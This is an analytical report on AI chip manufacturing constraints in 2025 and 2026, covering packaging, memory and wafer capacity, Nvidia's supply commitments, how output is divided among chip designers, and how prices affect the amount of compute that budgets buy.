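Packaging was the tightest input in the last quarter of 2024, when the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity. They used 99% in the next quarter, but TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to 84% by the end of 2025. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 64% in the last quarter of 2024 to 97% a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes the rise to memory-heavy chips such as the B300 and to US export controls, which shut Chinese buyers out of the market. Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual totals, and the 97% depends heavily on how Epoch AI dates Nvidia's inventory, but the direction fits what the suppliers reported.

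In 2026 wafers became scarce as well. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are all made with TSMC's N3 process, which until then had mostly been used for phone and computer chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for N3 was three times the available capacity. Chiam and colleagues project that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

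The 12% and 86% figures are not directly comparable because they cover different wafers and different chips. Epoch AI's 12% is the share of all 3 nm and 5 nm wafers worldwide used for the AI chips of four designers. SemiAnalysis's 86% is a share of TSMC's N3 wafers alone, and it includes the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. N3 made up 37% of Epoch AI's pool in 2025. At that share, 86% of N3 would be about 32% of the pool, plus any N5 wafers still used for AI chips. That is still a large increase from 12%, and it undermines forecasts that treated wafers as plentiful. With AI at 86% of N3, AI chip designers can no longer get many more N3 wafers by outbidding phone makers.

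Observers disagree about whether packaging is still a limit. Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that CoWoS was "tight but easing", since TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make. In July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to stress demand for TSMC's version. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, also reported a shortage in September. If TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its wafer output, both can be full at once, and expanding only one would add few chips.

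The memory shortage now extends well beyond HBM. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reported on a December forecast by IDC, which estimates that multi-year supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. Faisal (2026), in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*, makes clear that this half covers both DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage, so it isn't comparable with the 97% for HBM. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, found that AI companies and cloud providers were signing agreements of three to five years. IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026. SemiAnalysis calculates that a fall of that size frees only about 4% of the world's DRAM.

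TSMC said in October that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. But its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

### From wafers to chips

CoWoS capacity averaged roughly 100,000 wafers a month in 2026, and the formulas above can be used to calculate how many B300-class chips that would allow. Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer from the area of the parts. Two dies of about 800 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks, each 11 by 11 millimetres, cover nearly 2,600 square millimetres. With some space between them, the parts need an interposer about 52 millimetres square, and about 16 of those fit on a round 12-inch wafer.

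Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 used a packaging yield of 65% to 95%. The top of that range now looks most realistic, since *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported even higher yields in May. At a 95% yield, each CoWoS wafer produces about 15 working chips, and 100,000 wafers produce 1.52 million.

Cost estimates imply a similar number of chips per wafer. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per chip, and the component study assumes $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, which works out to about 15.

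To get 1.52 million working chips, TSMC has to start 1.6 million packages, which need 3.2 million working dies. About 62 dies of this size fit on a logic wafer, and at Epoch AI's central die yield of 60%, 37 of them work, so TSMC would need about 86,000 logic wafers a month. It would need 74,000 at a 70% yield or 129,000 at 40%. The packages would also need 461 million gigabytes of HBM, worth $6.9 billion at $15 a gigabyte.

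The table compares these needs with supply at the end of 2025. The last column shows how many B300s each input would have allowed if its entire supply had gone to them.

| Input | Needed per month for 1.52 million chips | Supply per month, end of 2025 | Chips that supply allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 100,000 | 70,000 | 1.06 million |
| N5 logic wafers (TSMC) | 86,000 | 192,000 | 3.4 million |
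| HBM | $6.9 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.82 million |

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production to about 820,000 chips a month. Raising CoWoS packaging capacity from 70,000 wafers to 100,000 would not have increased that number. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, the full 1.52 million chips would provide 3.8 million H100e a month, almost as much as the five largest designers sold in the whole third quarter of 2025.

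Yield matters because packages that fail still use up logic wafers and HBM. If only 65% of packages worked, the same 100,000 CoWoS wafers would produce 1.04 million working chips. Each working chip would contain 288 gigabytes of HBM but use up 443, including the memory lost in failed packages.

Other estimates imply fewer chips per wafer. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 595,000 CoWoS wafers for 5.4 million Nvidia chips, or about nine per wafer. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would yield about 900,000 chips. Nine is probably too low for a B300, because the wafer total covers some other Nvidia products and some chips that would ship the following year.

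The result also depends on the chip generation. Chiam and colleagues calculate that 25% of the N3 wafers intended for phones in 2026, or about 109,000 wafers, would make some 700,000 Rubin GPUs. That is six or seven per wafer, compared with nearly 18 B300s per N5 wafer in the calculation above. Die yield alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and they may be counting wafers for the N3 processors and network chips that go into the same racks. At that rate, TSMC's entire monthly N3 output at the end of 2025 would have made only about 850,000 Rubins. Wafers therefore limit Rubin production about as tightly as HBM limited B300 production.

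### Lithography machines and power

TSMC and the makers of advanced DRAM both need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so the supply of these machines limits production of both wafers and memory. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's machines, and TSMC said in October 2026 that equipment supply was still tight. The same machines can process more wafers when fewer layers need EUV, and TSMC's N3E process uses it for far fewer layers than the first version of N3 did. TSMC doesn't plan to use the next generation, High-NA EUV, until 2030. Cleanroom space seems to be the tighter limit for now, but the number of machines may matter more once the factories due in 2027 and 2028 have room for them.

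Electricity limits how many chips customers can install, but it affects production only if they order fewer as a result. A B300 can draw up to 1,400 watts, so 1.52 million of them would draw up to about 2.1 gigawatts. Their data centres would need about twice that, so operators would have to add more than 4 gigawatts of capacity every month. TSMC says that when it plans new factories, it considers its customers' finances, data-centre construction and power supply, and that it has sent a team to the United States to check on progress there. In October 2026 it concluded that demand still exceeded what it could make. TSMC benefits when investors believe this, but it also risks tens of billions of dollars a year on that judgment.

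## How scarce manufacturing capacity is divided among chip designers

TSMC and the memory makers can add little capacity within a year. A designer that wants many more chips next year therefore has to get a larger share of the output these suppliers have already planned, which leaves less for other designers.

### How a designer gets capacity

A chip designer first tells TSMC how many wafers it expects to need, on which node and when, and TSMC uses these forecasts to plan its factories. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis history of the two companies' relationship, reports that TSMC knew Apple's orders three years in advance. But customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so it is useful for TSMC to check, as it says it does, whether there will be money, buildings and power for the chips.

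The designer then signs long-term agreements to buy a certain amount over several years, and the supplier reserves the capacity. The designer may also pay part of the price in advance. In October 2025 Nvidia had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous digest of company filings. This was about 7% of its $50.3 billion in supply commitments, so Nvidia's bargaining power came mostly from its promise to buy.

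The last step is placing firm orders for particular chips. Nvidia places some of these orders more than a year before delivery, and it has to buy from each supplier separately: wafers and CoWoS from TSMC, HBM from three memory makers, and substrates from other companies. Google leaves part of this work to Broadcom, and Amazon relies on Marvell and Alchip for Trainium, according to Epoch AI. Chips that these partners haven't yet shipped don't appear on Google's or Amazon's balance sheet, so outsiders can see much less of the two companies' pipelines than of Nvidia's.

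When orders exceed capacity, TSMC decides who gets it. Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker" and found that in 2026 it gave AI customers clear priority over phone and computer makers. TSMC earns more on each AI chip because the dies are larger and the packaging is more complex. AI chips also account for most of its growth, and the AI labs' multi-year contracts make future demand easier to predict. These reasons for favoring AI customers don't explain how TSMC chooses between Nvidia and Google, so analysts have to infer that from what each company later ships.

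### Apple's role before Nvidia

Apple shaped TSMC's plans before Nvidia did. In 2013 TSMC committed $10 billion to a new generation of factories because Apple promised to fill them. TSMC borrowed the money with no contribution from Apple, which even suggested that TSMC cut its dividend. Apple's promise proved weaker than TSMC had hoped, because in 2015 Apple gave Samsung more than 60% of the orders for one generation of its chips.

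Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple's yearly spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, and that Apple took over half of the early output of every new node, sometimes nearly all of it. Apple's steady orders made it safer for TSMC to expand its capital spending, which averaged $2.4 billion a year from 2005 to 2009 and totaled $98 billion from 2019 to 2022, about ten times as much per year.

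For most of the AI boom, Apple and Nvidia hardly competed for capacity. Apple bought wafers on the newest node and used a different packaging process, while Nvidia used a node one or two generations older and needed CoWoS. That changed when Nvidia moved to N3 with Rubin. Kundojjala and colleagues project that Nvidia will use more N3 wafers than Apple by the end of 2027. They also project that Apple will have 48% of the N2 node, the first time in a decade that its share of a new node has been below half. They expect Apple's share to recover to 67% on the next node, A14, because TSMC is designing that node for phones as well as data centres. Nvidia's priority at TSMC may therefore depend on the node.

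### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia's binding orders for future parts and capacity have grown much faster than its sales. Boardroom Alpha reproduces the company's figure for October 2025. Hudson Labs, which compares company filings, gives the totals for April and July 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the latest figure.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Source |
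|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | Boardroom Alpha |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | Hudson Labs |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | Hudson Labs |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | Shilov |

The total grew almost eightfold in a year. Shilov also gives $540 billion, but that includes Nvidia's commitments to its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites a SemiAnalysis finding that supply commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter. That doesn't match the totals in the table, where the two most recent increases were $160 billion and $111 billion.

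Part of the growth in Nvidia's commitments comes from booking further ahead. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The products it sold therefore cost about $29 billion, and its $390 billion of commitments would cover more than 13 quarters at that rate. A year earlier, revenue was about $57 billion and commitments were $50.3 billion, enough to cover only three and a half quarters if the margin was similar.

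Memory accounts for another part of the increase. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*, reported that the $279 billion consisted mainly of long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory prices rose steeply over the same months, so some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more memory. According to Hudson Labs, the commitments also cover data-centre infrastructure and manufacturing facilities. Dividing the total by the cost of a chip would therefore greatly overestimate the number of chips.

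The commitments are better evidence that Nvidia can carry out its plans for the next year. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. She said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% and that limited supply accounted for the difference. She also said she was confident partly because the largest parts of the supply commitments fell in the first three years. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia had raised the forecast to about 75% by November, and that Kress said its supply agreements ran to the end of the decade.

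By a rough calculation, the $390 billion in commitments is large enough to support 75% growth in Nvidia's revenue. Revenue was $96 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2027 and $115.8 billion in the third. If the average of the two is typical of the year, annual revenue will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would take it to $741 billion. At the 72% to 73% gross margin that Nvidia forecast in August, the products would cost about $204 billion to make, just over half of the commitments.

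A 75% rise in revenue doesn't mean 75% more compute, because Nvidia planned price increases for the start of fiscal 2028 and sells more networking equipment and general-purpose processors with each new generation of chips. Forecasters have to adjust for both before converting revenue into H100e.

### How firm the commitments are

Nvidia says in its annual report that some of its orders are non-cancellable, so it is unclear how much of the $390 billion it could reduce or postpone. Nvidia can lose money on what it has ordered if demand disappears. After the US government restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of finished and unfinished H20s.

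Losses on the current commitments could be far larger. Kress expected about a quarter of fiscal 2028 sales to come from AI labs that Nvidia helps finance by investing in them or guaranteeing some of their obligations. If those labs couldn't pay, Nvidia would lose sales while still owing its suppliers. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Jensen Huang had begun to question whether the buying strategy was sustainable.

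If Nvidia cancelled an order, the manufacturing capacity would still exist. TSMC could offer the wafers to another designer with a finished design for the same node, and a memory maker could sell the HBM to anyone whose chips accepted that type of stack. World compute would therefore fall by less than the output Nvidia gave up, although the replacement chips would be delayed while other designers increased their orders.

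### Who gets the packaging

Epoch AI's component study breaks down CoWoS and HBM use by designer for the four large US designers. It doesn't give a wafer count for Amazon, but subtracting the other three designers' counts from the total leaves about 47,000 wafers.

| Designer | CoWoS wafers, 2024 | CoWoS wafers, 2025 | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 187,000 | 377,000 | 59% | 69% |
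| Google | 51,000 | 81,000 | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 49,000 | 55,000 | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | – | 47,000 | 7% | 6% |

JP Morgan's estimates are close to Epoch AI's for Nvidia in 2024 (192,000 wafers) and for AMD in both years (45,000 and 52,000). SemiWiki, an industry website, also gives similar shares of CoWoS demand, with 8% for AMD and 13% for Google. SemiWiki's figures are weaker confirmation, because Epoch AI takes most of its figures for total capacity from SemiWiki.

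Estimates of Nvidia's share of 2026 wafers depend on the total. In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast 595,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2026, about 60% of an expected total of roughly one million. If the total is 1.2 million, as the later supplier reports imply, 595,000 is just under half. Nvidia may also have ordered more since the forecast. "More than half" is a reasonable estimate for 2026, but the difference between 50% and 60% is about 120,000 wafers, more than Google used in 2025.

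Nvidia's share could fall in 2027 without reducing the number of chips it makes. Suppose that its share fell to 45% and AMD's rose to 20%, while capacity grew steadily over the year from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month. The year's output would be 1.98 million wafers. Nvidia would get about 890,000 of them, more than in 2026 even if it had 60% that year. AMD would get almost 400,000, which is more than Nvidia used in 2025 and seven times what AMD used in 2025. To reach a 20% share, AMD would therefore have to find enough memory, wafers and customers for several times as many chips.

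### Who gets the memory

Chip designers' shares of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) changed more in 2025 than their shares of packaging. Nvidia's HBM purchases grew from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. That increase made up about 94% of the market's growth and raised Nvidia's share from 46% to 69%. TrendForce's estimates for the year differ most from Epoch AI's for the smaller buyers. TrendForce gives AMD 10% and Amazon 8%, while Epoch AI gives them 7% and 6%.

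Designers and memory makers agree HBM prices in advance. Because ordinary DRAM has become at least as profitable as HBM, a designer that wanted more HBM would probably have to pay a memory maker more than the contract price to divert wafers to it. Chiam and colleagues expected this to become clearer in 2027, after the next round of price negotiations.

Technical requirements also affect which designers get which parts. Nvidia asked for HBM4 stacks that send about 11 billion bits a second through each connection, which memory makers found hard to produce at good yields. Chiam and colleagues judged in March 2026 that SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to meeting the requirement than Micron. Until Micron catches up, its HBM4 is of less use to Nvidia, though a designer with lower requirements could still buy it.

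### Whether early booking shuts rivals out

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's buying "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and other manufacturers. Alternatively, Nvidia's commitments may pay for capacity that suppliers would not otherwise build. Forecasters need to know which view is closer to the truth, because new capacity would increase the total number of chips rather than just change who gets them.

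Google, AMD and Amazon together nearly doubled their use of HBM in 2025, from about $3.7 billion to $7.2 billion, and CoWoS use by all companies other than Nvidia rose by about 64%. These data give little support to the claim that Nvidia deprived its US rivals of supply. HBM purchases by buyers outside the four designers in Epoch AI's data fell from roughly $6 billion to $3.5 billion, largely because US export controls stopped sales to Chinese companies.

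AMD's CoWoS use grew only 12%, but a lack of customers explains this at least as well as a lack of capacity. Epoch AI notes that demand for AMD's MI325X was weaker than expected and that export controls disrupted sales of another chip. AMD's stock of finished products doubled during the year, from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. These figures cover all of AMD's products, but a company mainly short of packaging would be unlikely to accumulate finished products.

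These data predate most of Nvidia's bookings, so they can't show what effect its $390 billion in commitments, up from $50 billion in October 2025, will have. N3 capacity is full, so a company can get more wafers only if another gives some up. Chiam and colleagues expect many of those wafers to come from phones and computers. Google has also done well so far during the N3 shortage. It had TPU v7 in production on N3 in 2025, before Nvidia's Rubin, and greatly increased its orders in 2026. Memory looks harder for Nvidia's rivals to get. Producers have sold all their 2027 output, much of it to Nvidia, so a rival that did not book early has few alternatives.

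The best evidence that Nvidia adds capacity comes from smaller suppliers. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would raise the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the full addition is due in the third quarter of 2028. The October agreements that Uko described follow the same pattern. Kinsus might have expanded for other customers anyway, but a multi-year agreement with Nvidia reduces the risk that its new capacity will go unused.

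The same fear probably helps explain why TSMC was slow to raise its capital spending after the AI boom began. Factories take years to build, and TSMC bears most of the loss if demand falls in the meantime, so caution is reasonable even when every customer is asking for more capacity. Binding commitments shift some of that risk to Nvidia, much as Apple's promised orders reduced TSMC's risk in 2013. These commitments are less necessary for memory, where prices are already high enough to encourage expansion.

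Timing explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. Nvidia's contracts can't lead to new factories before 2027 or 2028, so until then they mainly determine who gets the existing output. After that, they may increase total output, though not necessarily the number of AI chips. For example, making more substrates doesn't increase the number of chips if wafers or HBM remain scarcer. When a supplier dedicates its new capacity to Nvidia, as Kinsus plans to, rivals benefit only if Nvidia buys less from factories that also supply those rivals.

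### How much compute each input provides

Allocation also affects the world's total computing power, because designers get different amounts of compute from the same wafer or gigabyte of memory. Google rates TPU v7 at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2.3 H100e, and gives it 192 gigabytes of HBM. Amazon rates Trainium2 at about 1,300 trillion, or 0.66 H100e, with 96 gigabytes. The table compares them with three Nvidia chips.

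| Chip | H100e per chip | HBM per chip | H100e per 1,000 GB of HBM | H100e per CoWoS wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8.7 | 38 |
| TPU v7 | 2.3 | 192 GB | 12.1 | unknown |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 96 GB | 6.8 | about 17 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 12.5 | – |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 7.1 | – |

At $15 a gigabyte, the $35 billion of HBM sold in 2025 comes to about 2.3 billion gigabytes. A tenth of that would be enough for 2.0 million H100e in B300s, 2.8 million in TPU v7s or 1.6 million in Trainium2s. Moving a tenth of the world's HBM from B300s to TPU v7s would add 0.8 million H100e, about 8% of all the compute sold in 2025, with no increase in memory production. Moving it from B300s to Trainium2s would reduce the total by 0.4 million H100e. Both results assume enough wafers and packaging for the additional chips.

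For CoWoS, the B300 figure assumes about 15 working chips per wafer at 2.5 H100e each. The Trainium2 figure is rougher. Epoch AI estimates that 1.09 million Trainium2 chips were delivered in 2025 and that 390,000 would follow in the first quarter of 2026. Chips are delivered eight weeks after packaging, so about 1.2 million of these used CoWoS capacity in 2025. Amazon's 47,000 wafers therefore produced about 26 chips, or 17 H100e, per wafer. TPU v7 would need about 16 working chips per wafer to match the B300, which implies a package about the same size as the B300's.

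Chiam and colleagues calculate that about 700,000 Rubin GPUs could be made from logic wafers used for phone chips. The same wafers could instead make 1.5 million TPU v7s, which would provide the computing power of 3.5 million H100s. To match them, each Rubin would have to provide the computing power of 5 H100s, twice that of a B300.

H100e doesn't count memory, so an H200 scores 43% lower than an H100 in H100e per gigabyte only because it has more memory. The ratios undervalue the B300 relative to TPU v7 for the same reason. Shifting HBM from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise total H100e by more than it raised the world's capacity for inference.

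Uninstalled chips are a clearer loss. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held H200s containing 99 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), probably hoping to sell them to China. That much HBM is enough for about 340,000 B300s, which have the computing power of about 860,000 H100s.

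## What Nvidia's prices do to the amount of compute that money buys

Compute per dollar varies more between designers' chips than compute per gigabyte of memory does, because Nvidia sells its chips for several times what they cost to make. Anyone who forecasts compute from spending needs to know Nvidia's prices and when prices have no effect on the number of chips.

### What a B200 costs and what it sells for

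Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the first main version of Blackwell, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to produce, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |

The loss from failed packages is the least certain item, at $420 to $1,700, because many of the first Blackwell packages didn't work.

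Nvidia doesn't publish a price list. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts' prices for a full rack of 72 work out to $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but part of that pays for networking and for components that other companies supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia receives $33,000 to $42,000 in revenue per chip, and its database uses $37,000.

Economists measure the gap between price and cost with the Lerner index:

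Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. The index is zero when competition pushes the price down to that cost, and it approaches one as the cost becomes negligible relative to the price. For the B200 it is ($37,000 − $6,400) ÷ $37,000, or 0.83. The lowest price and highest cost give 0.78, and the highest price and lowest cost give 0.86, so uncertainty about the price and cost hardly affects the result.

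The $6,400 figure is an average cost rather than a marginal cost, and it excludes research and software. Those expenses are small next to the margin. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue, for the quarter to October 2026.

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.8% that quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. It is lower than the margin on a bare chip because Nvidia mostly sells boards and racks, and Epoch AI thinks it earns less on their other parts. Nvidia forecast a margin of 71% to 72% for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which would mean costs of 28 to 29 cents per dollar of revenue, up from about 25 cents.

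Memory is probably a large part of that increase, and a rise in memory costs can raise a chip's price by much more than the rise itself. To keep a 75% margin, Nvidia has to add four dollars to the price for every extra dollar of cost. Epoch AI applies this reasoning to the H200, whose additional memory cost about $1,000 and could have justified a $4,000 price increase. If HBM prices doubled, a B200 would cost at least $9,300 to make, and Nvidia would have to charge about $54,000 to keep its Lerner index at 0.83. If it passed on only the extra $2,900, the index would fall to 0.77 and buyers would pay 8% more. Shilov links the price changes planned for fiscal 2028 to rising costs, but the lower margin forecast suggests that Nvidia's prices aren't yet keeping up with those costs.

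### Two markups in a row

The $6,400 already includes other companies' profits. TSMC reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025, so a buyer of Nvidia chips pays TSMC's markup and then Nvidia's on top.

Economic theory predicts that when a maker and a seller each add a markup, they sell less than a single company would, because each ignores the profit the other loses when its markup reduces sales. Suppose buyers would take 100 units if the product were free and one fewer for each dollar of price, and each unit costs $20 to make. A single company that made and sold the product would earn the most by charging $60 and selling 40 units. If one company makes the product and another sells it, the maker earns the most by charging the seller $60. The seller then earns the most by charging $80, and buyers take only 20 units. The two companies together earn $1,200, while the single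 company would have earned $1,600.

Nvidia and TSMC can avoid some of this loss because they negotiate both quantities and prices years ahead. Their markups also differ greatly in dollars. The dies and packaging in a B200 cost Nvidia about $2,000, and Nvidia's gross profit was about $30,600 per chip. If TSMC earned its usual margin on those parts, its gross profit was about $1,200 per chip, or about 3% of the selling price, even though no other company could have made the chip in volume.

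If TSMC doubled its prices, a B200 would cost $2,000 more to make, which is 5% of its selling price. The selling price would rise by much more, about $11,600, only if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin. Buyers who switch to Google's or Amazon's chips avoid Nvidia's markup but still pay TSMC's. Google also pays a margin to Broadcom.

### The price of an H100e

Epoch AI's sales data for the third quarter of 2025 also imply spending of about $16,600 per H100e for Nvidia, $4,500 for Google's TPUs, $5,900 for Amazon, $10,200 for AMD and $28,400 for Huawei.

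| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | $25,000 | 1.0 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.5 | $10,800 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,059 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,737 | 2.3 | $5,000 |
| Huawei 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,100 |

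The B300 costs more per H100e than the B200 because it has more memory. The extreme case is Nvidia's H20, whose main attraction was its memory. Chinese buyers paid $12,000 for 0.15 H100e, or about $80,000 per H100e. A dollar spent on AI chips in China has bought much less rated compute than a dollar spent elsewhere.

Nvidia's price per H100e fell from an average of about $27,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $16,600 a year and a half later. Most of the decline came from the change from Hopper to Blackwell, which is 2.5 times as fast for about 1.5 times the price. A forecaster who divided Nvidia's sales in late 2025 by the early 2024 price would have underestimated the compute sold by 38%. Google's TPU prices fell even faster over the same period, from about $13,400 per H100e to $4,500, so Nvidia's compute went from twice the price of Google's to 3.7 times.

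The comparison overstates Google's advantage. It uses rated speeds, and a developer who gets a smaller fraction of the rated speed from a TPU than from a GPU saves less. Also, only Google pays the TPU price, which Epoch AI infers from the cost of the parts and an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. If the true price were 20% higher, the same spending would have bought 17% fewer TPUs.

The $4,500 leaves out what Google pays its own engineers to design the chips, but that can't account for the whole gap. Nvidia's operating expenses for all its products were $5.8 billion in the quarter to October 2025. If Google had spent that much on TPU design alone, it would have added about $7,300 per H100e. The total would then be $11,800, still 29% less than Nvidia's price.

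Including the rest of the server narrows the gap between Nvidia's price and the cost of a TPU. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s, including networking, sold for 38% more than the GPUs inside it. Adding 38% to Nvidia's $16,600 gives about $22,900. If a TPU needs the same $6,300 of equipment per H100e, its compute costs $10,800, and Nvidia's price is 2.1 times as high. Adding the cost of buildings and electricity would narrow the ratio further.

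### Converting a budget into compute

At the average price in the third quarter of 2025, about $13,100 per H100e, a chip budget of $100 billion buys 7.6 million H100e. The result depends on how buyers divide the money. If they move some of it from Nvidia to TPUs, the effect is:

change in compute = amount moved × (1 ÷ TPU price − 1 ÷ Nvidia price)

Moving $10 billion, a tenth of the budget, from Nvidia to Google removes 0.6 million H100e and adds 2.2 million, which raises the total by 21% to 9.2 million. If the budget also has to pay for servers, at $6,300 per H100e for every chip designer, the total is lower and the same shift increases it by only about 10%.

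Forecasts based on spending are therefore more sensitive to Nvidia's share of that spending than a forecaster who applies one average price might expect. The calculation also assumes that Google can get the chips. At the rate of the third quarter of 2025, the world spent about $100 billion on AI chips every six months, and Google's part of that was about $7 billion. Spending another $10 billion on TPUs would have required Broadcom and TSMC to deliver more than twice as many as they did.

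### When a lower price adds no chips

Supply is money-limited when buyers can't afford all the chips that factories could make, and capacity-limited when they could afford more than the factories can make. In its simplest form:

compute delivered = the smaller of (budget ÷ price, manufacturing capacity)

If suppliers could make 10 million H100e, buyers with $100 billion would take 7.6 million at $13,100 each, and a 10% price cut would raise that to 8.5 million. If suppliers could make only 7 million, buyers would take all of them at either price, so the cut would not increase the amount they bought. It would lower their spending from about $92 billion to $83 billion and reduce the chip designers' profits by the difference.

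In a capacity-limited market, moving money from Nvidia to Google also adds much less compute than the price gap suggests. $10 billion buys 233,000 B300s at $43,000 each, and these contain 67 million gigabytes of HBM. If memory makers have nothing more to sell, buyers who give up those B300s have only the freed memory to use, which is enough for 349,000 TPU v7s. Compute rises from 588,000 H100e to 813,000, a gain of 225,000, whereas the expected gain based on the price gap alone would be 1.4 million. The TPUs cost only $4.1 billion. Buyers can't get any more chips with the remaining $5.9 billion, though they could use it to outbid each other for memory.

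The whole market has been short of capacity in 2026, with memory sold out and Nvidia unable to meet all of its customers' demand. Supply has not always been this tight. Epoch AI estimates that the average H100 price fell from about $31,000 in 2023, when buyers reported a widespread shortage, to about $26,000 in 2025. By September 2024, SemiAnalysis had reported recent price cuts to between $20,000 and $23,000. A company with a long queue of buyers has little reason to cut prices, so the supply of Hopper chips had probably caught up with demand, although Nvidia may also have wanted to sell its remaining stock before Blackwell arrived.

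Some buyers are short of money even while chips are scarce. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes cloud companies and model developers that are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. They belong to a group of customers outside the hyperscalers that also includes governments and other businesses. The group's purchases almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and its share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. A lower price lets a buyer that is short of money get more chips, but in a year when capacity limits supply, those chips come from another buyer's share.

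### Whether Nvidia's margin holds output down

In the standard textbook argument, a monopolist sells less than competing companies would, because it has to lower its price on every unit to sell one more. In the example with a cost of $20, competing companies would sell 80 units at $20 each, while the monopolist sells 40 at $60. At a monopolist's most profitable price, the Lerner index equals one divided by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. An index of 0.83 would imply an elasticity of 1.2.

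That formula assumes that the company can make as many units as it wants, and Nvidia couldn't in 2026. When every input is sold out, one more chip costs more than $6,400, because Nvidia or a rival would have to give up another chip to make it. Part of the 0.83 is therefore a return on scarce capacity, which some company would collect even if ten designers competed. If Nvidia cut its prices, resellers and cloud companies might collect that return instead by charging more for the use of the chips.

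The shortage is evidence against the simplest version of the textbook argument, in which a monopolist holds back output to raise its price. Such a monopolist would charge enough that no customer was left waiting. Nvidia's customers wanted more than it could deliver at its current prices, so it was charging less than they would have paid. It also committed $390 billion to suppliers to get more parts, which a company trying to restrict sales would be unlikely to do. Perhaps it keeps prices below what customers would pay because higher prices would push more of them to design their own chips.

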